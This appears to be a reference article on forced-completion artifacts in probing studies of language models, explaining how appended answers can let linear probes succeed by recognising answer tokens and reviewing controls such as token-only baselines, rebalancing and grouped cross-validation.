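# Forced-completion artifacts in probing studies: when an appended answer makes a classifier seem to detect factual knowledge

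## What a probe reads after an appended answer

In research on the internals of language models, a forced-completion artifact is a misleadingly high score for a classifier. Experimenters append a right or wrong answer to a question, record the model's internal state after the answer, and train a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. When it succeeds, they often conclude that the model encodes the fact. But the classifier may have succeeded another way, such as by recognising the answer word, and would then do equally well on a model that had learned no facts.

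This conclusion is common in the literature. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a model's states for true and false statements, and concludes that the model determines truth in its early to middle layers. In *DePass* (2025), a paper on feature attribution, classifiers for the final token's state often exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle-to-late layers, which the paper interprets as a factual signal that becomes easier to separate with depth. Many such experiments use statements rather than questions, but a statement that ends in its answer, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", is arranged like a question with an answer appended.

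### Tokens, layers and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A short common word is usually one token, and a long drug name may be several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) tested appended answers on models as large as LLaMA-2 13B, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

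A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts a label from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the label is "right". Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Such a probe is linear, which means its boundary between "right" and "wrong" is flat. Even a flat boundary can split a few hundred points in 5,120 dimensions in almost any way, so researchers score a probe on states held out of training.

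Accuracy is the share of held-out states that the probe classifies correctly. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random state from the "right" group than to a random state from the "wrong" group. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so flipping the sign of the score would give a value near 1. AUROC can disagree with accuracy because it doesn't depend on a cutoff between the two classes.

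### Forced and generated answers

To generate an answer, a model computes probabilities for the next token at the end of the question, a sampling rule picks one token, and the model then processes that token as part of the text. With a forced answer, the experimenter picks the token instead. The same text yields the same hidden states either way, because nothing in the input marks who chose the last token. However, a model mostly writes answers to which it gave a fairly high probability, whereas a forced wrong answer may be one it would hardly ever produce.

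Researchers accept this difference for practical reasons. The labels are exact, because experimenters know which answer is right and have no free text to grade. They can append as many wrong answers as they need, even if the model seldom makes mistakes. When the answer is a single token, it is also clear which position to examine.

An experimenter can also control for the question by using a matched pair, in which the same question is run once with a right forced answer and once with a wrong one. Each hidden state depends only on its own and earlier positions, so both runs have the same hidden states up to the end of the question and can differ only from the answer token onward. The question's topic, length and phrasing therefore cannot explain the difference. Marín describes such pairs as isolating the effect of factual correctness, but a small example shows that they also capture something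 else.

### Four runs and four parts

Take two questions, "In the US, dial:" and "In the UK, dial:", and follow each with 911 or 999. (Some tokenizers split numbers into digits, and both answers would then begin with the same token, 9. The example assumes one token per number.) Write the hidden state at the answer token as

h(q,a) = m + u_q + v_a + w_qa

Here m is the average of all four states. The vector u_q is the average state for question q minus m, and v_a is the average state for answer a minus m. The last term, w_qa, is whatever remains, and it is specific to the pair of question q and answer a. Because w_qa is defined as the remainder, the equation holds for any four vectors, so it doesn't show how the model computes.

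With two questions and two answers, each part takes only two values, which are opposites. Let u be the US part, v the 911 part, and w the part for pairing "US" with 911.

| Text | Question part | Answer part | Pairing part | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the US, dial: 911 | +u | +v | +w | right |
| In the US, dial: 999 | +u | −v | −w | wrong |
| In the UK, dial: 911 | −u | +v | −w | wrong |
| In the UK, dial: 999 | −u | −v | +w | right |

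Only the sign of the pairing part follows the label in all four rows. Neither the number nor the country alone determines whether an answer is correct, so a probe that succeeds using only u_q or v_a has found no factual processing.

Suppose an experimenter uses only the US question. Subtracting the wrong state from the right one gives 2(v + w). This cancels the question part, as intended with a matched pair, but leaves the answer part. Every right run ends in 911 and every wrong run in 999, so a probe that detects 911 scores 100%. It does so even on the vector that enters the first layer, which at this position represents only the answer token.

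More data of the same kind would not separate "right" from "ends in 911", because the two labels match on every example and a probe fitted to either gets the same weights. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing and points out that the training data cannot show which of the two labels the probe measures. A test on the UK question could show this. The right state minus the wrong state is 2(w − v) there, so a probe that relies on v ranks the UK runs in reverse, with an AUROC of 0, and a probe that relies on w ranks them correctly.

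The answer part can be large in practice. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted hidden states for true and false statements. States at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false. Marks and Tegmark took their main measurements at the punctuation mark after the statement.

If the data contain all four runs in equal numbers, 911 and 999 are each right half the time, so the number alone predicts the label with 50% accuracy. The same is true of the country. Suppose that w is zero, and that a linear probe's weights turn u into x points and v into y points. Relative to the average, the right runs then score x + y and −x − y, and the wrong runs score x − y and −x + y. Both pairs average zero, so no cutoff can place both right runs above both wrong ones. A well-chosen cutoff can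 still classify three of the four runs correctly, for 75% accuracy, but the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of x and y. Logistic regression fitted to all four runs sets x and y to zero, so it performs at chance.

In this example, an answer is wrong when either the question concerns the US or the answer is 911, but not both. This rule is an exclusive-or, and Jayabahu uses that fact to argue that no linear readout of two such conditions alone can reproduce the label.

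The argument depends on the probe being linear. A classifier with a hidden layer can compute the exclusive-or of u and v, at least for questions that also occur in its training data, and the classifier itself would then be doing the pairing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell used such classifiers in 2023 to predict truthfulness from hidden states.

### What the pairing part can hold

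If a linear probe succeeds on all four runs, w is not zero, and the model processes 911 differently after "US" than after "UK". But that difference may have nothing to do with emergency numbers. The discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an Alignment Forum post, includes examples of exclusive-ors that probes could read although the model had no evident use for them. One example combined whether a statement is true with whether the word "banana" is present.

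A commenter there suggested interference as the cause. If the same attention heads (the components that carry information between positions) carry both features, each feature is slightly altered when the other is present, and a probe can detect that alteration if it is systematic. An alteration that arises by accident from one pairing has little reason to point in the same direction for other facts. If a probe trained on emergency numbers also succeeds on capitals or currencies, it has probably found something more general.

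Association is harder to exclude. "US" and "911" often occur together in text, as do "UK" and "999". A model that had only learned these associations would produce a pairing part with the same signs as a model that had stored which number reaches the emergency services, and the same would hold for capitals and currencies. Marks and Tegmark list "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China", among the features that a probe might detect instead of truth. They also measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, which was 0.95 for statements about the meaning of Spanish words and −0.89 for negated statements of the same type. If an experimenter collects only the affirmative statements, the labels for truth and probability nearly coincide, and balancing the answer tokens does not separate them.

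Wording can mislead a probe even when no single token reveals the label. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes failed to transfer from affirmative statements to negated ones, which suggests that the probes had learned something tied to the affirmative form. Question difficulty can also mislead a probe when right and wrong answers come from different questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained probes on the question alone to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Matched pairs remove this shortcut because each question appears once with each label.

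| Signal | What the probe picks up | Part of the state | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | which token stands at the answer position | v_a | 911 or 999 |
| Wording and format | a trait that right answers share, such as length or spelling | mostly v_a | right numbers in digits, wrong ones in words |
| Question difficulty | whether the model tends to answer this kind of question correctly | u_q | the US question may be easier than the UK one |
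| Plausibility | how well the answer fits the question by the model's own probabilities | w_qa | "US" makes 911 a likely next token |
| Truth | whether the answer is correct | w_qa | 911 is the US emergency number |

### A state trained for the next token

Reading the state after an appended answer also raises doubt about whether the probe detects factual knowledge. A model that writes its own answer selects 911 or 999 at the colon, before either token is present, and the state there is identical in both runs of a matched pair. Training shapes the state after 911 to predict the next token, perhaps a full stop or "immediately", and to provide information used at later positions. Next-token training does not directly reward judging whether the answer token is correct.

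Researchers can prompt a model to judge whether a statement is correct. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does this with a method called P(True), which places the statement in a prompt and offers the letters A for correct and B for incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the sum of the probabilities of A and B. The next token after this prompt is a judgment of the statement, unlike the next token after "In the US, dial: 911".

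Next-token training can still produce a true/false distinction as a by-product. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of annotated news articles, 2.09% of the event mentions labelled with certainty were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the rate expected if they were independent. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the text better by lowering its confidence in the usual answer to the next question. Consistent with this account, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones.

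The same work uses a toy one-layer transformer (the standard architecture of language models) to show how a pairing part can arise. At the answer token, the layer adds a vector that depends on the subject to a vector that depends on the answer. At this stage w is zero, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false without normalization, which rescales the state to a fixed length. When the answer is right, the two vectors partly cancel and their sum is shorter, so rescaling enlarges what is left. The amount of rescaling therefore depends on the match between subject and answer, which lets a linear probe separate true from false. In one-layer models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained with learned word vectors, probe accuracy also rose above the baseline only after normalization.

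In this toy world, the "true" answer is the one that frequently appears with a subject in the training data. If most training texts about the US had paired it with 999, the model would have placed 999 on the true side.

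## A study that forced right and wrong answers

Marín's study applies matched pairs to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. In the first version, from February 2026, he tested four models and concluded that a model actively suppresses the right answer after reading a wrong one. In a revision dated July 7, 2026, he kept the questions and the measurements, tested seven models, and withdrew or weakened several conclusions.

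### Three runs and five measurements

Marín ran each question as a matched pair, once with a right answer appended and once with a wrong one, and a third time with nothing appended, as a starting point. Subtracting the state at the end of the question from the state after the answer gives a displacement vector, which records how far the state moved and in which direction.

A single annotator wrote the questions, 100 for each subject, and sorted them into three categories. In the 182 "deep constraint" questions, a superficial cue points to the wrong answer and a rule of the subject points to the right one. For example, a 68-year-old retired client has to choose between high-yield bonds at 8% and treasury bonds at 4%. The higher return is the superficial cue, but treasury bonds are the right answer because high-yield bonds are too risky for a retiree. Another question asks whether to drive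 or walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance is a cue to walk, but the car has to be there. In the 66 "control" questions, the cue and the rule agree. In the 52 "neutral" questions, the difference between right and wrong doesn't depend on factual reasoning about the subject.

Marín took five measurements in every layer:

| Measurement | What it compares |
|---|---|
| State similarity | the directions of the right and wrong states |
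| Displacement | the directions and lengths of the two displacement vectors |
| Probe accuracy | how well logistic regression tells right states from wrong ones |
| Commitment ratio | the scores of the right and wrong answers as the next token |
| Attention | how much the answer position draws on words that express the subject's rule |

He compared the directions of the displacement vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle layers, the average similarity fell to between 0.65 and 0.80, depending on the model. The average ratio of the vectors' lengths stayed within 5.5% of 1 at the four depths he lists, and usually within 2%. He therefore describes the two runs as rotating apart. But two unrelated words in the same position might also produce displacements of similar average length and different direction,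 and he did not test this.

### Probe accuracy and transfer

The probes worked in six of the seven models. Depth in this table runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the last layer.

| Model | Layers | Peak accuracy | Depth of peak | Accuracy at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 24 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
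| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |

Marín used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the states into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. The peak for LLaMA-2 13B averages 0.85, with a spread of 0.08. Each part contains about 120 of the 600 states, so chance variation alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.03. If 0.08 is also a standard deviation, the probe probably did better on some kinds of question than on others. The peaks are also slightly inflated, because each is the highest score among a model's 16 to 40 layers, all tested on the same data.

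He then trained probes on one subject and tested them on another. In all six models, transfer between finance and medicine was far better than transfer to or from transport. This is evidence against the simplest artifact, because a probe that responded only to the word "treasury" would not work on medical questions. The finance and medicine probes must have detected something the two subjects share. Marín suggests that the pattern follows how often the subjects occur together in training text. The answers could also explain it, because in the published examples the right answer for both subjects is the cautious option, and a probe that detects caution would transfer between them.

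In the first version, probes trained and tested on the same subject have an AUROC of exactly 1.00, which is surprisingly high given a cross-validated accuracy of 0.85. One subject supplies only 200 states, so few that probes tested on their own training data would be expected to score perfectly. If the probes were tested that way, part of the drop between subjects would be due to overfitting, not to differences between finance and transport.

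### The test on neutral questions

In the first version, Marín writes that if a probe also succeeds on the neutral questions, it is detecting forced-completion artifacts, because those questions involve no factual constraint. This test is sensible, but readers can't apply it because neither version reports probe accuracy by category.

The overall accuracy also isn't enough to tell whether a probe passes the test. An 85% total could come from scoring 85% in every category, which would fail, or from scoring at chance on the 52 neutral questions and about 92% on the other 248, which would pass.

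The first version does report cosine similarity by category. In LLaMA-2 13B, the similarity between the right and wrong runs fell to a minimum of 0.49 on factual questions and 0.59 on neutral ones. Those are drops of 0.51 and 0.41 from 1, so about 80% of the divergence appears without a factual constraint. The share is higher when measured as angles, which are 61 degrees on factual questions and 54 on neutral ones.

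Most of the divergence therefore comes from something other than the factual constraint, most likely the different answers in the two runs. The probe may not rely on these sources in the same proportion, because it needs a difference that points in a consistent direction across questions. Even a small difference of this kind can support high accuracy, while a large one is no use if its direction varies. The extra divergence on factual questions could therefore contain most of what the probe uses, or very little of it.

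### The commitment ratio

The claim of "active suppression" came from a different measurement. The logit lens is a way of reading a middle layer's hidden state as next-token scores, by applying the model's output layer to it as though it came from the last layer. Marín used it to compare two scores at each depth, R for the right answer token and W for the wrong one. His commitment ratio is

κ = exp(R) / (exp(R) + exp(W))

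This is the right token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. It equals 0.5 when their scores are the same and approaches 1 when the right token's score is much higher.

In the right runs of LLaMA-2 13B, κ rose from 0.50 at the input to 0.77 at the last layer. In the wrong runs, it fell to 0.08 at about 85% of the model's depth, where the wrong token had 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 times the probability of the right one. Marín assumed that a model with no preference would have a κ of 0.5. Since 0.08 is far below that, he concluded in the first version of the paper that the model was suppressing the right answer.

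The word "suppression" suggests that the right token's score goes down, but κ depends only on the difference between R and W. It falls just as far if R stays the same and W goes up by the same amount.

Marín read the scores after the answer, so in the emergency-number example κ would compare 911 and 999 as the next token after "In the US, dial: 999", where neither is likely. If the model gave 999 a probability of 0.23% and 911 a probability of 0.02%, κ would be 0.08, although the model would almost always write something else. A low κ also means that the model is more likely to repeat the wrong answer than to write the right one. If it were rejecting the wrong answer and about to correct it, κ should rise.

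### Copying as an alternative

Language models tend to raise the scores of tokens that already appear in the text. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this contextual entrainment and documents it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, including LLaMA-2 13B. The experiments placed a passage before a query and measured how the next-token scores changed. Scores rose for tokens from the passage even when they were random words from a collection of English texts. They rose much more when the passage was a false statement similar in form to the query, and such a passage resembles a forced wrong answer. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect as log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q), the change in the log-probability of a token w when a context c precedes the query q. This change should be positive on average for tokens that appear in the context.

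A rough calculation shows whether copying of this kind could produce Marín's numbers. The calculation is this reference's own and does not appear in either version of the study. It uses the logit margin R − W, which equals ln(κ/(1 − κ)) and is also called the log-odds. Let p be the model's preference for the right token whichever answer was appended, and let s be the shift towards the appended token. Then

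margin after the right token = p + s

margin after the wrong token = p − s

so p is half the sum of the two margins, and s is half their difference.

For LLaMA-2 13B, a κ of 0.08 in the wrong run corresponds to a margin of −2.44. Marín reports κ values from 0.77 to 0.90 for the right run, which correspond to margins of 1.21 to 2.20. The table lists p and s for both ends of that range and for two other models.

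| Model | κ, right run | κ, wrong run | p | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, lower value | 0.77 | 0.08 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, higher value | 0.90 | 0.08 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The copying term is large in every row, and the factual preference is close to zero or slightly negative. A negative p would be unsurprising for this dataset because 182 of the 300 questions contain a cue that favours the wrong answer. With no factual preference and s = 2, κ would be 0.88 after the right token and 0.12 after the wrong one. Copying can therefore explain the low value without any suppression.

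The inputs are averages over many questions, and they come from slightly different depths because the wrong-run values are minima and most of the right-run values are from the last layer. The average of κ also doesn't convert exactly into an average margin. More importantly, any two margins can be split into a p and an s, so the calculation can't show that copying is the cause. It only shows that 0.5 is the wrong baseline, because a model that copies gives values well above 0.5 in one run and well below it in the other, even if it doesn't otherwise favor either answer.

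### What the revision withdrew

In the revision, Marín accepts that in the wrong run the model may be rejecting a wrong fact, or its state may only be conforming to the token it has to process. He writes that only a random-token control, an extra run with an unrelated token appended, could separate these readings, and he has not yet run one. He also lists as missing a logit lens measurement at the end of the question, before any answer appears. This would estimate the factual preference p more directly and needs no new runs.

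The revision only partly withdraws the earlier interpretation. The title still refers to how transformers reject wrong answers, and the gap between κ and 0.5 is still called "suppression depth". Marín still argues that neutral context-following can't easily explain the result, because a model that treated both answers as equally valid would give a κ of about 0.5 in both runs. This argument doesn't account for copying. The revision is also more cautious about cause, because swapping hidden states between the runs did not identify any layer that consistently restored the right answer.

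The other withdrawn claim was about model size. In the first version, Qwen2 1.5B showed no difference between right and wrong answers, and Marín took this as evidence of a scale threshold below which models don't process facts in this way. In the revision, he says a tokenizer fault probably caused the result. Qwen2's tokenizer splits some of the financial and medical answers into several pieces, so his code read the state at the wrong position. He now leaves open whether such a threshold exists, though one of the models he added, Llama 3.2 1B, is smaller than Qwen2 1.5B and its probe reached 0.74.

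The tokenizer may not be the whole explanation. Marín says the split answers are financial and medical, so the transport questions should still have produced a normal result. The last pieces of two different words would normally have different hidden states, yet κ was 0.50 in every layer. The ratio of displacement lengths is also the same to three decimal places at all four depths he lists. This would make sense if the values came from a single layer, and the first version mentions a "single valid layer" for Qwen2. Numerical overflow could leave only one layer usable. In *when i use torch.float16,i face this problem*, the Hugging Face user als-991011 reported invalid values from a related Qwen2 model in the same half-precision number format that Marín used. This is one user's report about a different model, so overflow is only a possible cause.

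### Which token did the probe read?

Marín describes every answer as a single token, but his published examples are longer. The right answer to the bond question is "Treasury bonds. High-yield bonds carry significant default risk inappropriate for a retiree's portfolio." In a medical example about a patient with a headache who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the right answer begins "Acetaminophen. Aspirin interacts with warfarin". He may have appended only the first word and kept the rest as an explanation. However, "acetaminophen" is unlikely to be one token in these models, and Marín mentions in the first version that "warfarin" becomes three.

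Marín's results for the embedding layer, the vectors that enter the first layer, also raise doubts. These vectors represent only the tokens themselves, so two different answer tokens should have different vectors, but he reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00 between the two displacements. If the vectors for the right token, the wrong token and the last token of the question had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the similarity would be 0.5. It would be 1.00 if both runs ended in the same token.

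The published answers all end in the same token, a full stop. If Marín appended the whole text of each answer and read the state at its last position, the vectors at the input would be identical, the probe would start at chance, and κ would start at 0.50. He reports all three. This explanation is inferred from the numbers and could be checked against his code, but the revision has a placeholder where the address of the code should be.

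Several other results would then have simpler explanations. A probe at the full stop could use anything in the preceding sentences. The right answers in the finance and medicine examples are both warnings about risk ("significant default risk" and increased "bleeding risk"), whereas the transport answer is only that the car has to be at the car wash. This shared wording could help a probe transfer between finance and medicine but not to transport.

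The attention measurement has a similar problem. In the right runs, 60% to 65% of the attention from the answer position went to the marked words, compared with 42% to 46% in the wrong runs. Marín says he marked these words in the question, but the marked words for the bond example include "default", "risk" and "inappropriate", which occur in the right answer but not in the question. If the runs contained the full answers, the right run had more marked words to attend to.

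Copying would also affect the two runs unequally. In the finance and medicine examples, the right answer mentions both options and the wrong answer mentions only the wrong one. The wrong token would therefore gain a lot in the wrong run, while both tokens would gain in the right run and partly cancel out. This fits a κ further from 0.5 after a wrong answer than after a right one. The car-wash example shows the opposite pattern, since its wrong answer mentions both walking and driving. Three examples are too few to show which pattern is more common in the dataset.

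If Marín did append single tokens, the token alone could reveal the label, as in the emergency-number example. The transport questions are the most exposed to this risk. Some resemble the car-wash question and others concern objects too heavy or bulky to carry on foot, and in both groups "drive" is the natural right answer and "walk" the natural wrong one. Suppose that 61 of the 100 transport questions are deep-constraint questions (the average for the three subjects), that "drive" is right in all 61, and that the other 39 are split evenly between the two answers. The rule "drive is right, walk is wrong" would then classify about 80% of the transport runs correctly, which is within the range of 74% to 85% that the probes reached.

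The real distribution may be more balanced. Balanced answers would explain the chance accuracy at the embedding layer, but so would a full stop in every run. A token-only baseline, a classifier given only the appended answer token, would measure how well the tokens predict the labels. It requires only the list of answers, not a language model, but Marín includes it in neither version and does not list it among the missing controls.

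## Keeping the identity of the answer token out of the result

If "drive" is the right answer to most of Marín's transport questions, a probe can score well on them just by recognising that word. With short answers, such as single words, yes or no, and option letters, experimenters can measure this shortcut exactly. They can also remove most of it before they run a language model. The procedure has five steps:

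1. Count how often each answer token is right and how often it is wrong.
2. Compute the token-only baseline.
3. Rebalance the questions until the baseline is at chance.
4. If there are enough different answers, test the probe on tokens that don't occur in its training data.
5. Keep both runs of a question in the same cross-validation fold.

### The score of the token alone

Suppose "drive" is the right answer to 80 of 100 questions and "walk" to the other 20. Running every question with both answers gives 200 rows.

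| Forced answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| drive | 80 | 20 |
| walk | 20 | 80 |

The rule "drive is right, walk is wrong" uses only the answer token, and it classifies 160 of the 200 rows correctly, an accuracy of 0.80. A probe accuracy of 0.85 is therefore only 0.05 better than this rule, even though it is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing when half of the rows are right.

AUROC has the same problem. If one right row and one wrong row are drawn at random, 64% of the time the right row ends in "drive" and the wrong one in "walk". Another 32% of the time, both end in the same word, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. When every question is run with the same two answers, the token-only accuracy and AUROC both equal the share of questions on which the more common answer is right.

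Two probes could each classify 170 of the 200 rows correctly, an accuracy of 0.85, but perform differently on the two kinds of question. One might get 85% of the rows right for each kind. The other might get all 160 rows from the "drive" questions right but only 10 of the 40 from the "walk" questions. Averaging the accuracies for the two kinds of question gives 0.85 for the first probe, 0.625 for the second, and 0.50 for the token rule.

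A probe can use the same shortcut with any variable visible to it, if the success rate varies with that variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a case in which a probe could reach a high AUROC by inferring a state's position in a written chain of reasoning and predicting the success rate at that position.

### Rebalancing the answers

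The simplest remedy is to drop 60 of the "drive" questions, which brings the token-only baseline to 0.50 but discards most of the data. Giving each "walk" question four times the weight keeps all 100 questions. The 20 "walk" questions then contribute most of the random error, so the result is about as precise as one from 64 balanced questions. Writing 60 new "walk" questions is better, if the subject allows it.

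Experimenters should balance the training data as well as the test data. A probe trained on the original 200 rows may learn the token and then score 0.50 on balanced test rows, even if the states also contain factual information. Experimenters also have to repeat the count for every subset they score separately, because a surplus of "drive" in one subject can cancel a surplus of "walk" in another.

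When the answers are option letters, experimenters can rotate the options so that the right answer appears equally often at A, B, C and D. If they append each of the four letters to every question in turn, three quarters of the appended answers are wrong. A classifier that always outputs "wrong" then has an accuracy of 0.75, so AUROC is easier to interpret than accuracy.

When a dataset has many different answer words, the right answers to some questions can serve as the wrong answers to others. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) does this with a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the appended text states its final position. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths, and a classifier given only the stated position scored 0.500. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output margin scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model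 to track, they scored only 0.58 and 0.54. If the stated positions had revealed the label, the probe should have done well on the long paths too.

Reshuffling answers among questions can lower cross-validation scores. Suppose "Lima" is right for a question about Peru and wrong for one about Japan, and only the Peru row is in the training data. A token-only classifier learns that "Lima" is right and then misclassifies the Japan row. Such errors can push its score well below 0.50, and they would also reduce the accuracy of a probe that partly relies on the token.

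Exchanging answers between two questions prevents a classifier from scoring well just by recognizing the answer token. For example, pairing questions about the capitals of Peru and Japan with both "Lima" and "Tokyo" gives four rows, and each question and each answer appears in one correct row and one incorrect row. If an experimenter puts all four rows in the same fold, no answer in the test data occurs in the training data, and a classifier that uses only the token scores exactly 0.50. The two questions should be of the same type, because "Lima" would be an absurd answer to a question about a composer.

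Testing on new words also checks whether the probe has found something general. A probe trained on a few words may learn how the state after "Tokyo" changes when the question is about Japan, and this may differ from the change after "Lima" when the question is about Peru. But words with related meanings have similar vectors, so a probe trained on "treasury" may also respond to "bonds". If all the right answers in a study are cautious ones, the probe can still use that shared meaning to identify them, even when it is tested on held-out words.

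### Why both runs belong in one fold

Cross-validation that splits rows at random often puts one of a question's two runs in the training data and the other in the test data. Let c be the average of the question's two states minus the average of all states, and let d be half the difference between the two states (right minus wrong). Relative to the average of all states, the right run's state is then c + d and the wrong run's is c − d.

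Training on the right run pushes the probe's weights towards c + d. This changes the score of the wrong run in proportion to

(c + d) · (c − d) = |c|² − |d|²

If the shared part c is longer than d, the change is positive, so the probe tends to label the wrong run as correct and its accuracy falls. If d is longer, the change is negative and accuracy rises. Splitting pairs can therefore bias the result in either direction, even if the probe has learned nothing that applies to other questions.

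The bias is worst when an experimenter first subtracts each question's average, c, to remove its topic. This sets c to zero, so the two runs become exact opposites, d and −d. A probe with enough dimensions to memorise the training run will then also classify the test run correctly, even if the experimenter tossed a coin to choose which run in each pair to label "right".

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring each of the model's own answers with a probe that was not trained on the same question. In comparisons across questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. They still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty can't do.

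Questions that share a source, such as a passage or a picture, also belong in the same fold.

### Holding the answer fixed

Another way to exclude the token's identity is to compare only runs that end in the same token. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, did this for models that take both images and text. They used POPE, a set of 9,000 yes-or-no questions, on 500 pictures, about whether an object is in the picture. They forced both "Yes" and "No" after each question and trained a logistic regression to tell right answers from wrong ones. No picture appeared in both the training and test data.

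Wang and colleagues' classifier uses attention rather than hidden states. For every attention head, it takes the shares of the answer token's attention that go to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output. They pointed out that the forced token determines the label for any given question, so they trained and tested the classifier separately on the "Yes" runs and the "No" runs, and also computed a token-only baseline. The table shows the AUROC for each.

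| Model | "Yes" runs | "No" runs | Both | Token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.500 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.968 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.500 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.500 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.500 |

Wang and colleagues correctly conclude from their results that the identity of the forced token doesn't explain the classifier's success, but the results don't show that the classifier detects a response to a right or wrong answer. When every run ends in "Yes", the label depends only on the question and the picture. "Yes" is right only if the dog is in the picture, and the model could have encoded the dog's presence before it processed any answer.

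In the notation of the emergency-number example, a state in the "Yes" runs is m + u_q + v_yes + w_qa. The answer part v_yes is constant, but a classifier can now predict the label from the question part u_q, a shortcut that matched pairs had prevented. This may be why all six models have slightly higher scores within one answer than on both answers together.

A question-only baseline would measure the shortcut, and it has two useful versions. The first gives a classifier the text of the question without the picture. If people appear in most of the pictures asked about and giraffes in few, the word "person" or "giraffe" alone predicts whether "Yes" is right. The second gives the classifier the model's internal state at the end of the question, after the model has processed the picture. A high score there would be evidence that the model had recognised the object, but not evidence about the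 forced answer. Only an improvement over this second baseline could come from processing the answer. Wang and colleagues report neither version.

They could also have trained the classifier on the "Yes" runs and tested it on the "No" runs. A classifier that detects whether the answer matches the picture would rank the "No" runs correctly, while one that detects the dog would rank them almost perfectly in reverse, because a visible dog makes "No" wrong.

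The scores on both answers together are stronger evidence than the scores within a single answer. When both answers are forced on every question, a question-only classifier is at chance and the token-only baseline is 0.500. As the emergency-number example showed, a linear classifier can't succeed by adding the question signal to the token signal. An AUROC of 0.906 to 0.974 therefore means that the attention pattern depends on the combination of answer and picture.

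That combination need not be truth, since the probability the model gave the forced token already yielded an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.95. The classifier's AUROC also varied with the choice of absent objects. It ranged from 0.960 to 0.989 when they were random, but from 0.870 to 0.959 on POPE's "Adversarial" subset, which uses absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The classifier may therefore rely partly on whether an object suits the scene.

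The controls cover only one of the study's two yes-or-no benchmarks and only the attention-based classifier. Wang and colleagues also trained a hidden-state probe for comparison, which scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on POPE, but they did not run the controls on it.

### Removing the token by subtraction

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the token's effect from the hidden states. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels showing which answers are right. CCS influenced much of the later work on truth probes, although they tested it on models that are now several generations old, such as T5 and GPT-J.

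CCS first runs each question twice, once with "Yes" appended and once with "No". It then averages the states from all the "Yes" runs and subtracts that average from each of them, and does the same for the "No" runs.

The effect is easy to work out. Over all the questions, the question parts u_q average zero, and so do the pairing parts that go with "Yes". The average "Yes" state is therefore m + v_yes. Writing w_q for the pairing part after "Yes", subtraction leaves

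"Yes" run: u_q + w_q

"No" run: u_q − w_q

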